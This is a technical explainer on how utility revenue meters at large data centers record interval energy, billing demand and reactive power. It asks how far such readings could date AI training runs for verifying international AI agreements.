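# Interval revenue meter data at large data centers and the dating of AI training runs

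## Delivery points, billing meters and training runs

A large data center, like a steel mill, receives its electricity over high-voltage lines. The utility hands over the power at an agreed delivery point, where a revenue meter, used for billing, records the energy delivered in each interval of 5 to 60 minutes. The utility or the wholesale market operator keeps the readings. They form a dated history of the site's load, though they weren't collected to track what the customer's computers were doing.

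Some researchers who study rules for artificial intelligence (AI) would also like to use such records to date AI training runs. Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, and the processors draw a great deal of power throughout. If a site's load jumps one afternoon, stays high for seven weeks and then drops, the readings might show when a run began and ended. The reliability of that inference depends on what the meter measures, where it is installed, and what a training run looks like from outside the site.

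### Power, energy and load factor

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy, and at large data centers it is measured in megawatts (MW, a million watts). Energy is power multiplied by time, measured here in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws a steady 100 MW for 15 minutes uses 25 MWh. The meter stores the energy, and dividing it by the length of the period gives the average power, so 25 MWh over 0.25 hours is 100 MW. If the site drew 150 MW for the first half of the period and 50 MW for the second, the meter would store the same 25 MWh.

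Utilities usually charge large customers for both energy and peak power, because supplying energy takes fuel and meeting peak demand takes lines and transformers large enough to carry it. Part of that capacity sits unused whenever the customer draws less than its peak. Load factor is average power divided by peak power over the same period. *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S* (2026) surveys 65 tariffs and service rules. Of these, 90% define a large load by its size in megawatts or megavolt-amperes (a related unit that also counts current doing no net work), and a quarter use megawatts and load factor together.

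A site that trains models around the clock would be expected to have a high load factor, but the monthly figure is a poor guide to when a run began. Suppose a site draws 20 MW for the first half of a 30-day month and 100 MW for the second half, because a run began on the 16th. Its average is 60 MW and its load factor is 0.60. A site that alternated every day between twelve hours at 100 MW and twelve hours at 20 MW would have the same load factor, energy use and peak, so only the series of interval readings would distinguish the two.

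### The delivery point and its meter

Most customers take power from a utility's distribution network, the lower-voltage lines that run along streets. According to the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey v 3.0* (2026), large users in many cases need a direct connection to high-voltage transmission lines instead, and data centers have drawn most of the recent attention. The commission's threshold for a large user is 500,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which a 100 MW data center would use in five hours.

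The delivery point is where the utility hands over the power and measures it for billing. TNMP, a Texas company that owns and runs power lines, defines delivery in its tariff as the movement of power and energy through its lines and transformers "from the Point of Supply to the Point of Delivery". The customer is generally responsible for the equipment beyond that point, which is substantial at transmission voltage. CenterPoint Energy, another Texas utility, requires a customer that takes service from its 138-kilovolt system to provide its own substation, and treats that substation as an integral part of the network. Grid engineers tend to refer instead to the point of interconnection, which is an electrical term rather than a commercial one, though the two points are often in the same place.

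The delivery point has a meter for billing, and the bill depends on more than a monthly total. TNMP calculates its charges from billing determinants, which can include energy, the customer's own highest demand in the month, power factor (the ratio of real power to apparent power) and the customer's demand at the system's peak in each of four summer months. The tariff defines demand as the rate of energy use at an instant or averaged over a designated period. Billing demand is whichever measure of demand the rate schedule charges for, usually the highest interval average in the month. To bill for a customer's own peak, a utility needs to know how large it was, but to bill for the customer's share of the system's peak, it also needs to know when each reading was taken. Without those time stamps, no one could hope to date a training run from the meter data.

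Because of its position, the meter also cannot show which building or machine used the energy. For each interval it records a single net load for the whole site, which is the energy used by computers, chillers, pumps and lights, plus losses in the site's own equipment, minus whatever on-site generators and batteries supply.

### What the computers and the cooling draw

Computing equipment takes most of a data center's load. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) puts its share at up to 90%, with cooling and electrical plant making up the rest. The industry's usual measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy of the whole facility divided by the energy of its computing equipment. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that overhead takes 9.1% to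 16.7% of facility energy at a PUE between 1.1 and 1.2. At those ratios, a reading of 100 MW at the delivery point would correspond to about 83 to 91 MW of computing.

That range matters for estimating how many chips were running, but much less for dating a run, since a large jump in computing load causes a large jump at the meter whatever the exact overhead. Cooling load also varies, because chillers work harder in hot weather. Where 9 to 17 MW of a 100 MW load is overhead, a heat wave could plausibly shift the reading by a few megawatts with no change in computing.

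### A training run in outline

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its output. A single chip would take far too long, so developers spread the work over many accelerators, which are chips designed for this kind of arithmetic, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Mughees and colleagues describe runs that keep thousands of accelerators at or near rated power for several days to several months. Their example is Llama 3 405B, a language model that Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

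The load of such a run can be roughly estimated from hardware data. Vercellino and colleagues at the National Laboratory of the Rockies rate a server in their cluster with four H100s and two CPUs at 3,520 W under full load, or 880 W per GPU. At that rate, 16,000 GPUs draw about 14 MW, and a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 brings the site to between 15 and 17 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rounder rule of 10 MW per 10,000 H100s, which gives 16 MW. Real runs probably draw somewhat less than their rated power much of the time, but the order of magnitude is not in doubt, and a utility would notice a customer of that size.

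The chips in a training run work in step. About once a second, they compute and then exchange results, drawing more power while computing than while communicating. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, point out that every step waits for the slowest GPU, so one faulty component holds back the entire run. The same coupling makes a run conspicuous in a site's load, because thousands of machines start and stop together. If those machines served unrelated customers, they would start and stop at different times, and the total load would change gradually.

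A training run begins with a ramp in power. Vercellino and colleagues recorded power ten times a second while they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model (fine-tuning adapts an existing model) on 2 to 16 servers. In every configuration, the machines spent about three minutes loading the model and preparing the data before the regular pattern of training began. A run on thousands of servers may well need longer, but if it did not, the whole ramp could fall within a single five-minute meter reading.

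The run then enters a steady period, holding its load near one level for weeks. Mughees and colleagues write that, hour by hour, training resembles a large and fairly firm industrial load. Overheated chips and congested network links can still slow a run by tens of percent for periods ranging from tens of seconds to hours, according to work that Kimpson and colleagues cite, and daily temperature changes shift its speed by another 1% or 2%. Runs also stop when equipment fails, or pause for seconds while the machines save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which work can resume. An hour's stoppage would pull down four or five consecutive 15-minute readings, but a checkpoint pause of a few seconds would barely change the average for its interval.

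The end of a run can be the least visible stage. The load falls within one or two readings if the operator has no other work for the chips, but a waiting job may take over the same machines within minutes, leaving a brief dip or no change in the readings.

### The idle level

Published figures differ on how far the load falls when the chips have no work. The idle level is the power that computers and cooling draw when no job is running. Vercellino and colleagues measured 72.5 W for an idle H100 on their own hardware, against a maximum of 700 W, and 64.1 W for each idle processor socket. For a server with four GPUs and two sockets, that totals about 418 W, or 12% of the fully busy figure. Neither figure includes memory, storage or network equipment. Mughees and colleagues give an idle floor of 20% to 25%. A facility's power falls toward this level within seconds when the accelerators wait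 on communication or a checkpoint.

The two figures describe different conditions. In the second case the program is still on the chips. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) reports that a GPU can keep drawing substantial power while a live job does almost nothing, whereas an unused GPU returns to its baseline. The effect appeared on all six GPU platforms in the study, in both training and inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). In principle, a load series should therefore be higher when a run has paused for repairs with its program still loaded than when the site has no job at all. But the gap may be only a few percent of full load, and changes in cooling or in the site's other work could hide it.

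### Why anyone asks

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would need some way to check on one another. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) listed ten methods, including energy monitoring, for finding undeclared data centers and catching unauthorized training runs. They reasoned that if a party knows roughly how much energy reached a data center, it can estimate how many calculations the chips completed and compare the estimate with an agreed limit. They conceded that coarse measurements might catch only large violations.

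Proposals for AI agreements still include power monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, found it in five of the eight proposals they compared. They write that a utility can see a continuous load of 10 MW, but "load magnitude alone does not identify a facility as AI-specific", because smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals can have the same flat profile. They are concerned with finding hidden sites. Someone who already knows that the customer is a data center can rule out a smelter, but still has to work out what the data center was doing.

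The literature is no more encouraging about using coarse data for that narrower problem. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that a site's overall power signature reveals very little about its computations, though it can help expose undeclared data centers. They add that even detailed power data from inside a facility did not yet identify workloads reliably. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes a similar point about other heavy computing, such as climate simulation and financial modelling, and criticizes the lack of published false-positive rates for detecting training from power data.

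Kimpson and colleagues have since tested a detection method, though only on simulated data center power. It identified at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The method tracks the once-a-second rhythm of training iterations, so it needs a meter that samples at least twice a second. A billing meter on a 15-minute interval records one value for every 1,800 that such a meter would take. Kimpson and colleagues also say that the meter detects "a periodic schedule, not training itself".

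### The question in three parts

An analyst therefore cannot use billing data to answer the question as Kimpson and colleagues put it, but can reasonably use a series of interval readings to try to determine when a run started, over which weeks it held steady, and when it stopped. The start should appear as an upward change point (a time at which the average level shifts), the steady period as a long stretch near one level, and the stop as a downward change point.

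Interval meter data can show that the load at a delivery point rose by 80 MW between 14:00 and 14:15 on 3 March, provided the meter and its clock are accurate. Concluding that a training run began that day also requires assuming that nothing else raised the load. The operator may instead have switched on a new hall of servers, moved users' requests in from another site, or shut down a generator that had been supplying part of the load. A training run can also begin without any rise in load if it takes over chips from an old run.

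A fall in load is no easier to interpret. On 10 July 2024, a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia led many data centers to switch to their own backup systems, and Mughees and colleagues report that demand on the grid dropped by about 1,500 MW. A similar fault in July 2026 cut demand by more than 3,000 MW. Delivery-point meters would have dated both drops correctly, but the drops would not have marked the end of computing jobs wherever batteries and generators kept the computers running.

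Meter data can rule out a training run more firmly than it can confirm one. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that an operator can show its chips are not taking part in a large training run if the chips are not receiving the power they would need. They think the site's power draw, together with knowledge of its on-site generation, can probably establish this. A site with no generation of its own that never drew more than 5 MW in a given month did not host a 16 MW run that month.

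## How the meter produces interval energy and billing demand

An operator who uses meter data to show that a site never drew more than 5 MW depends on the equipment between the high-voltage line and the stored reading. A billing meter cannot connect directly to a 138-kilovolt line, so instrument transformers supply it with scaled-down copies of the line's current and voltage. The meter multiplies the two, adds up the energy and stores a total at the end of each interval. The utility then scales that total up to match the real load.

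ERCOT, which runs the grid and the wholesale market in most of Texas, gives detailed rules for this equipment in its *Settlement Metering Operating Guide* (2026). The guide covers the meters that ERCOT reads itself to settle that market. A utility that reads a data center's meter for a retail bill may follow other rules, but its equipment works the same way.

### From the line to the meter

A current transformer produces a small current in proportion to the large one in the line. A 600:5 transformer delivers 5 amperes (A) when 600 A flow in the line, so it divides the current by 120. A voltage transformer does the same for voltage. For example, a 1200:1 transformer turns 120,000 volts into 100. ERCOT sets the rated output of current transformers at 5 A and gives 115 or 69 volts as the typical output of voltage transformers.

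High-voltage lines carry power on three conductors, called phases, and a full metering installation has a current transformer and a voltage transformer on each. Two sets are sometimes enough, because a meter needs one measuring element fewer than the number of wires in the circuit. The engineer André Blondel worked this out in 1893, according to ANSI, the American standards body. ERCOT accepts two current transformers on a grounded three-wire transmission line if no load beyond the meter connects a phase to ground, because such a load would give current a path that the two transformers don't measure. The utility must confirm every year that no such load exists.

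Suppose a data center draws 100 MW at 138 kilovolts, with a power factor of one, so that all of the current does net work. Three-phase power is then √3 × voltage × current, and the current in each phase is

100,000,000 ÷ (1.732 × 138,000) ≈ 418 A.

At unity power factor, a 100 MW load served at 138 kV draws about 418 A on each phase, which a 600:5 current transformer reduces to 3.49 A. The voltage between each phase and ground is 138,000 ÷ √3, or about 79,700 volts, and a 1200:1 voltage transformer reduces it to 66.4 volts. The meter therefore measures 231.5 watts (W) per phase, or 694.4 W for all three. To recover the real load, the utility multiplies this by both transformer ratios, 120 × 1,200 = 144,000, which gives 100 MW.

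### Counting the energy

An electronic meter samples the small current and voltage several thousand times a second. For each phase it multiplies every voltage sample by the current sample taken at the same instant, then averages the products:

*P* = (*v*₁*i*₁ + *v*₂*i*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*i*ₙ) ÷ *n*

This method gives the correct real power even when the current lags the voltage or has a distorted waveform, because it works instant by instant. The meter calculates reactive energy from the same samples and stores it in separate channels.

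The meter multiplies average power by elapsed time and adds the result to a running total of energy. Many meters also keep an interval count, which goes up by one each time a fixed amount of energy has passed. At the end of the interval, the meter stores the count and resets it to zero.

If each count represents 0.1 watt-hours at the meter, it represents 14.4 kWh on the line. A steady 100 MW load uses 25,000 kWh in 15 minutes, so the meter stores 1,736 counts, which convert to 24,998 kWh. The remaining 1.6 kWh goes toward the first count of the next interval. One count more or less changes the 15-minute average by 58 kW, or about 0.06% of the load.

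The utility chooses how much energy each count represents. ERCOT requires meters that can store at least 4,000 counts in 15 minutes, and it asks utilities to set the energy per count so that normal load produces at least a quarter of the maximum count. The 1,736 counts in the example are 43% of a 4,000-count maximum. For meters that store kilowatt-hours directly, ERCOT asks utilities to choose an accumulation rate that keeps energy from carrying over from one settlement interval to the next.

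A wrong multiplier can produce a false change point. If a utility replaces 600:5 current transformers with 1200:5 units but leaves the multiplier at 144,000, every later reading is half of what it should be. A steady 100 MW site then appears to drop to 50 MW on the date of the maintenance visit. ERCOT requires the utility to submit its multiplier calculation and photographs of the nameplates on new or replacement transformers, so a careful analyst could check for this error in Texas.

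The meter's clock decides where one interval ends and the next begins. ERCOT requires a clock that it can reset remotely and that drifts by no more than two minutes a week when it does not follow the grid's frequency. A clock that is two minutes slow closes each interval two minutes late. If the load rises from 20 MW to 100 MW at exactly 14:15, the reading labelled 14:00 to 14:15 includes two minutes at 100 MW and averages 30.7 MW instead of 20. An error of two minutes hardly affects an estimate of the day a training run began. At the permitted rate of drift, though, an uncorrected clock would be off by a full 15-minute interval after seven or eight weeks, about the length of a long training run.

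### What the accuracy classes mean at 100 MW

Manufacturers sell meters and instrument transformers by accuracy class. Under Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *S-E-07—Specifications for the approval of measuring instrument transformers*, a transformer's class means its errors stay within specified limits under prescribed conditions of use. A particular transformer may be much more accurate than its class requires.

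Meters of class 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 are accurate to within 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% of the true value at full load. According to ANSI, the separate American standard for these classes, C12.20, is now part of C12.1-2024. ERCOT's guide requires every meter to meet class 0.2. When calibrated at a power factor of 1, a meter must be accurate to within 0.15% at both the full test current and a tenth of it.

ERCOT's standard accuracy class for both kinds of instrument transformer is 0.3%, and its optional class is 0.15%. IEEE, the engineering society that writes the American transformer standards, added the 0.15 classes to complement the capabilities of electronic meters.

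| Equipment | Class | Largest error at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Meter | 0.1 | 100 kW |
| Meter | 0.2 | 200 kW |
| Meter | 0.5 | 500 kW |
| Current or voltage transformer | 0.15 | 150 kW |
| Current or voltage transformer | 0.3 | 300 kW |

At a load of 100 MW, a class 0.2 meter with class 0.3 transformers could be wrong by 0.8%, or 800 kW, if all the errors were at their limits and in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, and combining them as the square root of the sum of squares gives about 470 kW. With class 0.15 transformers, the two figures are 500 kW and 290 kW.

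The wires between the transformers and the meter also introduce error. ERCOT allows a voltage drop of up to 0.3 volts in them, which is 0.45% of a 66.4-volt signal. At that limit, the meter would read a 100 MW load about 450 kW too low. Actual drops are probably much smaller, since electronic meters draw very little current.

Instrument transformers can also shift the timing of the measured current relative to the voltage, as *Instrument Transformer Errors* (2016), from the wholesale market operator PJM, explains. Real power is voltage × current × the cosine of the angle between them (the power factor), so an error in the angle changes the power reading. At a power factor of 1.0, a shift of 0.1 degrees changes the reading by less than 0.001%, but at 0.6 the same shift changes it by 0.23%. The accuracy classes cover loads with power factors from 1.0 down to 0.6 lagging.

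Current transformers can be less accurate at low load. At 20 MW, the example site draws 84 A through transformers rated for 600 A, or 14% of their rating. The American standard allows a class 0.3 current transformer an error of 0.6% at a tenth of rated current, twice the limit at full current. Even so, 0.6% of 20 MW is only 120 kW. ERCOT tells utilities to consider minimum as well as peak load when they choose the transformer size.

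None of these errors matters much for dating a run, because they are mostly constant. A transformer that reads 0.3% high this week will very probably read 0.3% high next month, so an increase from 20 to 100 MW would appear as an increase of 80.24 MW on the correct day.

When the meter and the delivery point are on opposite sides of a power transformer, the utility has to adjust the readings for the energy lost between them. AEP Ohio (2026), which serves central Ohio and its many data centers, may multiply readings by 1.01 under its general service schedule if it measures at the low-voltage side of a customer's transformer, or by 0.98 if it measures at the high-voltage side of its own. On a 100 MW load, those corrections are 1 MW and 2 MW, more than the worst-case error for a class 0.2 meter with class 0.3 instrument transformers. Other utilities program the loss calculation into the meter,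 as ERCOT's rules provide. Anyone comparing two copies of a site's readings would need to know whether each already includes the correction.

### Interval lengths and the rules that set them

Interval length depends more on market rules than on technology. Electronic meters can generally record at several interval lengths, and operators choose the one that suits local settlement.

| Interval | Where | Rule | Reading at a steady 100 MW |
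|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Eastern and southern Australia | Five-minute settlement rule, in force since October 2021 | 8,333 kWh |
| 15 minutes | Texas | ERCOT's settlement rules | 25,000 kWh |
| 15 minutes | European Union | Electricity balancing regulation of 2017 | 25,000 kWh |
| 30 minutes | Great Britain | Balancing and Settlement Code | 50,000 kWh |
| 60 minutes | Load reports in PJM | PJM's reporting rules for utilities | 100,000 kWh |

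Some sites have meter data at several interval lengths. In 2016 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered market operators to settle real-time energy at the interval they use to dispatch power plants, which is five minutes. It did not require every customer's meter to record at that interval, and utilities in PJM have generally reported load by the hour. AEP Ohio, a PJM utility, bills general service customers on half-hour demand, which it cannot calculate from hourly totals. An analyst who wants the most detailed record of an Ohio data center would therefore do better to ask the utility than the market operator.

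### Billing demand

*Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) defines a demand charge by the customer's highest rate of use. Utilities usually measure that rate as the highest average over 15 or 30 minutes rather than at a single instant, because a momentary surge when equipment starts has little to do with how large a transformer the customer needs. AEP Ohio uses the "single highest 30-minute integrated peak" in the month, where "integrated" means averaged over the half hour.

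The same schedule lets AEP Ohio use a thermal demand meter, an older device in which the load heats an element that slowly moves a pointer. The pointer leaves a marker at its highest position, so a meter reader can see the peak demand but not when it occurred.

Utilities average demand over either block or rolling intervals. Block intervals follow the clock, with one ending at 14:15 and the next at 14:30. Rolling intervals are the same length but start more often, such as every five minutes, so they overlap. Suppose a site normally draws 60 MW, and an equipment test raises its load to 100 MW from 14:05 to 14:20. The block from 14:00 to 14:15 has five minutes at 60 MW and ten at 100 MW, an average of 86.7 MW. The next block averages 73.3 MW. A 15-minute rolling demand that updates every five minutes includes the window from 14:05 to 14:20, which averages 100 MW. The customer is therefore billed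 for 13.3 MW more under the rolling method, although the load is the same.

A training run that stays at 100 MW for weeks would have the same demand by either method, but the method affects what the customer pays for a short peak. A single short peak, such as one from a load test, can set the demand figure for a month with no training run.

### Ratchets and minimum demands

Under many tariffs, the demand a customer pays for can also differ from the demand the meter measured. One reason is a ratchet, a rule that carries part of an earlier peak into later bills. Under AEP Ohio's general service schedule, a customer above 100 kW pays for at least 60% of the amount by which its highest billing demand in the past 11 months exceeded 100 kW. A site that reached 100,000 kW in July and then dropped to 20,000 kW would still pay for 59,940 kW, unless a minimum based on its contract was higher.

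Rules for large data centers are stricter because a utility may build lines and power plants for a customer that then uses much less power than it requested, or never arrives. Bertolacini and colleagues, in a report funded by the data center company CloudHQ, cite a count of 25 US utilities in 19 states with approved data center tariffs, 18 of them approved in 2024 and 2025.

Ohio's regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered one of these in July 2025. In May 2026, before the company reissued it that August, AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* covered new data center loads above 25 MW. Monthly billing demand could not be lower than 85% of the customer's highest billing demand in the past 11 months, or than a floor based on contract capacity, the monthly peak the customer had agreed to pay for, whichever was greater. For contracts above 75 MW, the second floor was 57.5 MW plus every megawatt above 75, up to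 85% of the contract. A 100 MW contract therefore had a floor of 82.5 MW, and the 85% limit began to apply at about 117 MW.

Virginia also sets a minimum charge, but bases it on contracted demand rather than earlier peaks. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) created a rate class, GS-5, for customers of Dominion, the state's largest utility, with a demand of at least 25 MW and a load factor of at least 75%. From January 2027, these customers will pay distribution and transmission charges on at least 85% of their contracted demand and generation charges on at least 60%. Some companies in the case wanted to base the minimum on a rolling 12-month average. The commission refused, but allowed exemptions for necessary and planned maintenance.

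These floors can account for nearly all of a customer's demand charges. Bertolacini and colleagues modelled a 100 MW data center under GS-5 and estimated $236 million in demand-related revenue over the life of the assets, $219 million of it from the floors. They used existing charges as a stand-in for some that Dominion had not yet settled, so the dollar figures depend on those assumptions. Still, if about 93% of the demand revenue comes from the floors, the customer would owe most of it whether the chips were training a model or idle.

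### Why a monthly bill loses the dates

Suppose a data center in Ohio has a 100 MW contract, has finished its ramp-up years, and normally draws 20 MW. A training run raises its load to 100 MW at noon on 19 May and ends on 9 July. The July peak sets a floor that keeps the billing demand at 85 MW from August through the following June, even though the site has gone back to 20 MW. After that, the contract floor of 82.5 MW applies. Judging by billing demand alone, the customer would seem to use more than 80 MW for over a year after the run ended. Some bills also show the measured peak, which would narrow the end of the run to a month.

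Monthly energy is more informative and can give a start date under favorable conditions. May has 744 hours, and the site uses 20 MW in 444 of them and 100 MW in the other 300, for a total of 38,880 MWh. An analyst who knows from the April and June bills that the load was 20 MW before the run and 100 MW during it can subtract 20 × 744 = 14,880 MWh and divide the remaining 24,000 MWh by the 80 MW increase. The result is 300 hours, which puts the start at noon on 19 May when counted back from the end of the month.

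The calculation only works if the load rose once and then stayed up. If warm weather had raised the load from 20 to 22 MW before the run, the calculated start would be 11 hours too early. If the run had stopped for two days after it began, with the load back at 20 MW, the calculated start would be two days too late. The method cannot date a run that starts and ends within the same month, because a ten-day run that begins on the 3rd produces the same energy and peak as one that begins on the 18th.

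A 15-minute meter stores 2,976 readings in May. The reading for the interval ending at noon on the 19th is 5,000 kWh, and the next is close to 25,000 kWh if the ramp takes only a few minutes. The utility calculates the bill from the sum of the readings and the largest reading, neither of which depends on their order.

### What else the meter can record

Large-customer meters often have features that billing does not use. Depending on the model, they can store load profiles at intervals of a minute or less, record voltage and current waveforms during a disturbance, and send live power values to a control room every few seconds. A meter that samples thousands of times a second briefly holds the once-a-second power swings of training in its working memory before adding the samples into the interval total.

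Utilities may add channels to an ERCOT meter for their own purposes, but any extra channel that ERCOT collects must use the same interval as the settlement data, so a one-minute profile would have to reach the utility by another route. Where the owner of a battery site calculates the site's own consumption, it has to send the figure to the meter at least every four seconds, but the meter adds these values into interval energy, so the four-second detail is lost.

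The event log may be more useful for dating a run. ERCOT meters record power losses, clock resets, configuration changes, and switches into test mode, which stops the meter from adding energy to the interval data. A test could therefore appear in the readings as a sudden drop, which an analyst could identify from the log. The meters also log when the voltage on a phase falls below a threshold, which the utility sets between 75% and 85% of the normal value. If the load fell by 80 MW in the same minute as a logged voltage dip, the most likely explanation would be a transfer to backup power, as happened in Northern Virginia in July 2024, rather than the end of a training run.

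Most utilities have no billing reason to collect these finer records. For example, to calculate a demand of 100 MW over a half-hour interval, AEP Ohio needs only the energy used (50,000 kWh) and the length of the interval (30 minutes).

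## Reactive power and power factor

AEP Ohio can calculate demand in kilowatts from energy and time alone, but a site can draw more current than those kilowatts require, and the lines have to carry all of it. Settlement meters therefore record reactive energy as well as real energy. An analyst who obtains a large site's readings may get both, and the reactive readings might help explain why the load changed.

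Real power, in megawatts, does net work, such as running chips and turning pumps. Motors and transformers also need magnetic fields. They take energy from the line to build each field and return it a fraction of a second later, 120 times a second on a 60-hertz grid. The exchange averages to zero, but the current that carries it still heats the wires. Engineers measure it as reactive power, in megavars (Mvar). Apparent power, in megavolt-amperes (MVA), is voltage times current, whatever the timing between them. If the current lags the voltage by an angle θ, then

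*P* = *S* cos θ, *Q* = *S* sin θ, and *S*² = *P*² + *Q*²

where *P* is real power, *Q* is reactive power and *S* is apparent power. The power factor, *P* ÷ *S*, is therefore cos θ. In a capacitor the current leads the voltage instead, and the capacitor releases energy just as a motor is storing it. Engineers therefore say that motors draw reactive power and capacitors supply it.

### The channels and the calculation

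Real and reactive energy can each flow toward or away from the customer, which gives four combinations, called quadrants. ERCOT assigns these quadrants to the meter's recording channels as follows.

| Channel | Energy recorded | Quadrants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | kWh from the grid to the site | 1 and 4 |
| 2 | kvarh from the grid to the site | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | kvarh from the site to the grid | 3 and 4 |
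| 4 | kWh from the site to the grid | 2 and 3 |

A load-only meter needs the first three channels, and a bidirectional meter needs all four. A data center that never exports power always operates in quadrant 1, with a lagging power factor, or quadrant 4, with a leading one.

Suppose a 100 MW site uses 25,000 kWh in 15 minutes and the meter records 5,000 kvarh in channel 2. The apparent energy is √(25,000² + 5,000²) = 25,495 kVAh, so the power factor is 25,000 ÷ 25,495, or about 0.98. The site draws 100 MW, 20 Mvar and 102 MVA. At 138 kV its current is 427 A per phase, compared with 418 A at a power factor of 1. The heat lost in the line rises with the square of the current, so it is 4% higher.

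Reactive power can change direction within an interval. If the site drew 20 Mvar for half of the 15 minutes and supplied 20 Mvar for the other half, channels 2 and 3 would each record 2,500 kvarh. Subtracting one from the other gives a power factor of 1, while adding them gives 0.98, which better describes the current on the line.

The reactive reading is also more sensitive to timing errors. At 100 MW and a power factor of 1, a phase shift of 0.1 degrees in the instrument transformers hardly changes the real power reading but changes the reactive reading by about 0.17 Mvar.

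### What low power factor costs

A data center's reactive demand can determine whether the grid can serve it. *AC Assessment of DC Power Flow Screening for Data Center Hosting Capacity* (2026) describes 123 plans that had passed a check that covered only real power. When a fuller model added the reactive demand of a data center at a power factor of 0.98 lagging, about 203 Mvar for every 1,000 MW, only 10 plans still passed. In 111 of the 113 that failed, at least one line or transformer exceeded its apparent power limit.

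Utilities recover the cost in several ways. Some bill for demand in kVA, so the site in the example would pay for 102,000 kVA, or for 111,000 kVA if its power factor fell to 0.90. Others raise the billed kilowatts when the power factor is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, a 100 MW site at 0.90 would pay for 100 × 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 105.6 MW. *Understanding Power Factor and Its Impact on Industrial Utility Costs*, a guide from a data-logger supplier, puts the usual threshold at 0.95 to 0.96, though tariffs may differ. Some utilities charge directly for reactive power above an allowance.

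A power factor threshold of 0.95 allows about 8,200 kvarh for every 25,000 kWh, so the site in the example would pay nothing extra at 5,000 kvarh. A customer close to the limit can install capacitors on its own side of the meter. The meter then records the corrected power factor, so it may be hard to infer much about the site's equipment from the readings.

### What each kind of equipment contributes

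Server power supplies convert alternating current to direct current, and most include a correction stage that makes the current follow the voltage. Ali, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Steady-State Equivalent Circuit Model for Data Center Loads*, set the reactive power of these supplies to zero. In their model, cooling motors and auxiliary equipment account for all of the site's reactive power, and the cooling load does not vary with server activity.

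If that were accurate, a site's power factor would fall whenever its computers went idle. With the split used in *Dynamic Modeling of Transmission Networks, Grid-Following Inverters, and UPS-Based AI Data Centers* (2026), a 100 MW site has 60 MW of computing, 30 MW of cooling and 10 MW of other load. If it draws 20 Mvar, its power factor is 0.98. Ali and colleagues assume that an idle server uses half of its maximum power, so idling would reduce the site's load to 70 MW and, with the same 20 Mvar, its power factor to 0.96. Vercellino and colleagues' measurements imply an idle level of 12%, which would reduce the load to 47 MW and the power factor to 0.92.

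Cooling in a modern data center probably draws less reactive power than this. Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026) say in *Large Loads*, a report for an association of grid engineers, that nearly all cooling fans and pumps run on variable-frequency drives or electronically controlled motors. A drive converts the supply to direct current before it feeds the motor, so the motor's magnetizing current circulates between the drive and the motor and mostly stays off the grid.

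Many sites also have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery-backed unit between the grid and the servers. In the most common design, the UPS input stage controls the power factor on the grid side, according to Meier and colleagues. The UPS can also run in a bypass mode, which saves energy by skipping the power conversion but lets the servers' own power factor reach the grid. A change of mode could therefore change the kvarh readings even if computing stays the same. *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through* (2025) explains that UPS and battery inverters can also supply reactive power by adjusting the timing of their current. Part of the reactive record may therefore reflect a control setting.

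Cables behave as capacitors, and so do the filters that keep electrical noise from the converters off the supply. APC's *Impact of Leading Power Factor on Data Center Generator Systems* (2018) describes computing equipment that draws leading current, which can make backup generators unstable. A capacitor's reactive power output depends on the voltage, not on server load. A 34.5-kilovolt cable with a capacitance of 0.25 microfarads per kilometer in each phase supplies about 112 kvar per kilometer whenever it is energized.

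Transformers draw reactive power that rises with the square of the current. *Dynamic Modeling* gives reactances of 0.020 and 0.024 per unit, on a 100 MVA base, for the two transformer stages between the transmission line and the servers. Together they draw 0.044 × 100 = 4.4 Mvar at 100 MVA and a twenty-fifth of that, or 0.18 Mvar, at 20 MVA.

Suppose the same site has filters and cables that supply a constant 5 Mvar, and that everything else runs at a power factor of 1.

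| Load | Transformers draw | Filters and cables supply | Stored in channel 3 in 15 minutes | Power factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 4.4 Mvar | 5.0 Mvar | 150 kvarh | almost 1 |
| 20 MW | 0.18 Mvar | 5.0 Mvar | 1,205 kvarh | 0.97 leading |

When computing stops, real energy falls to a fifth of its earlier level and reactive energy rises eightfold. If the site had fixed motors instead of fixed capacitors, reactive energy (channel 2) would stay level. If the UPS held the power factor constant, reactive energy would fall in proportion to real energy and add no information.

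### What the reactive series can add

The reactive series may be most useful for dating a run because it reflects equipment that is switched on but not yet busy. A new job on existing servers uses filters and cables that were already energized, so the kvarh should change only by the extra draw of the transformers. A new hall adds its own filters, cables and transformers, which should shift the kvarh as soon as the operator energizes them, perhaps weeks before a large job starts. An 80 MW jump with little change in reactive energy would therefore suggest a new job on existing servers, but only at a site whose power electronics do not control reactive power.

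Other events can also change the reactive series. NI4AI's *Power Factor Analysis* explains that most loads draw reactive power and that utilities install capacitor banks to supply it. If a data center switched on its own 10 Mvar bank, the reactive energy metered in each 15-minute interval would shift by 2,500 kvarh with no change in real load.

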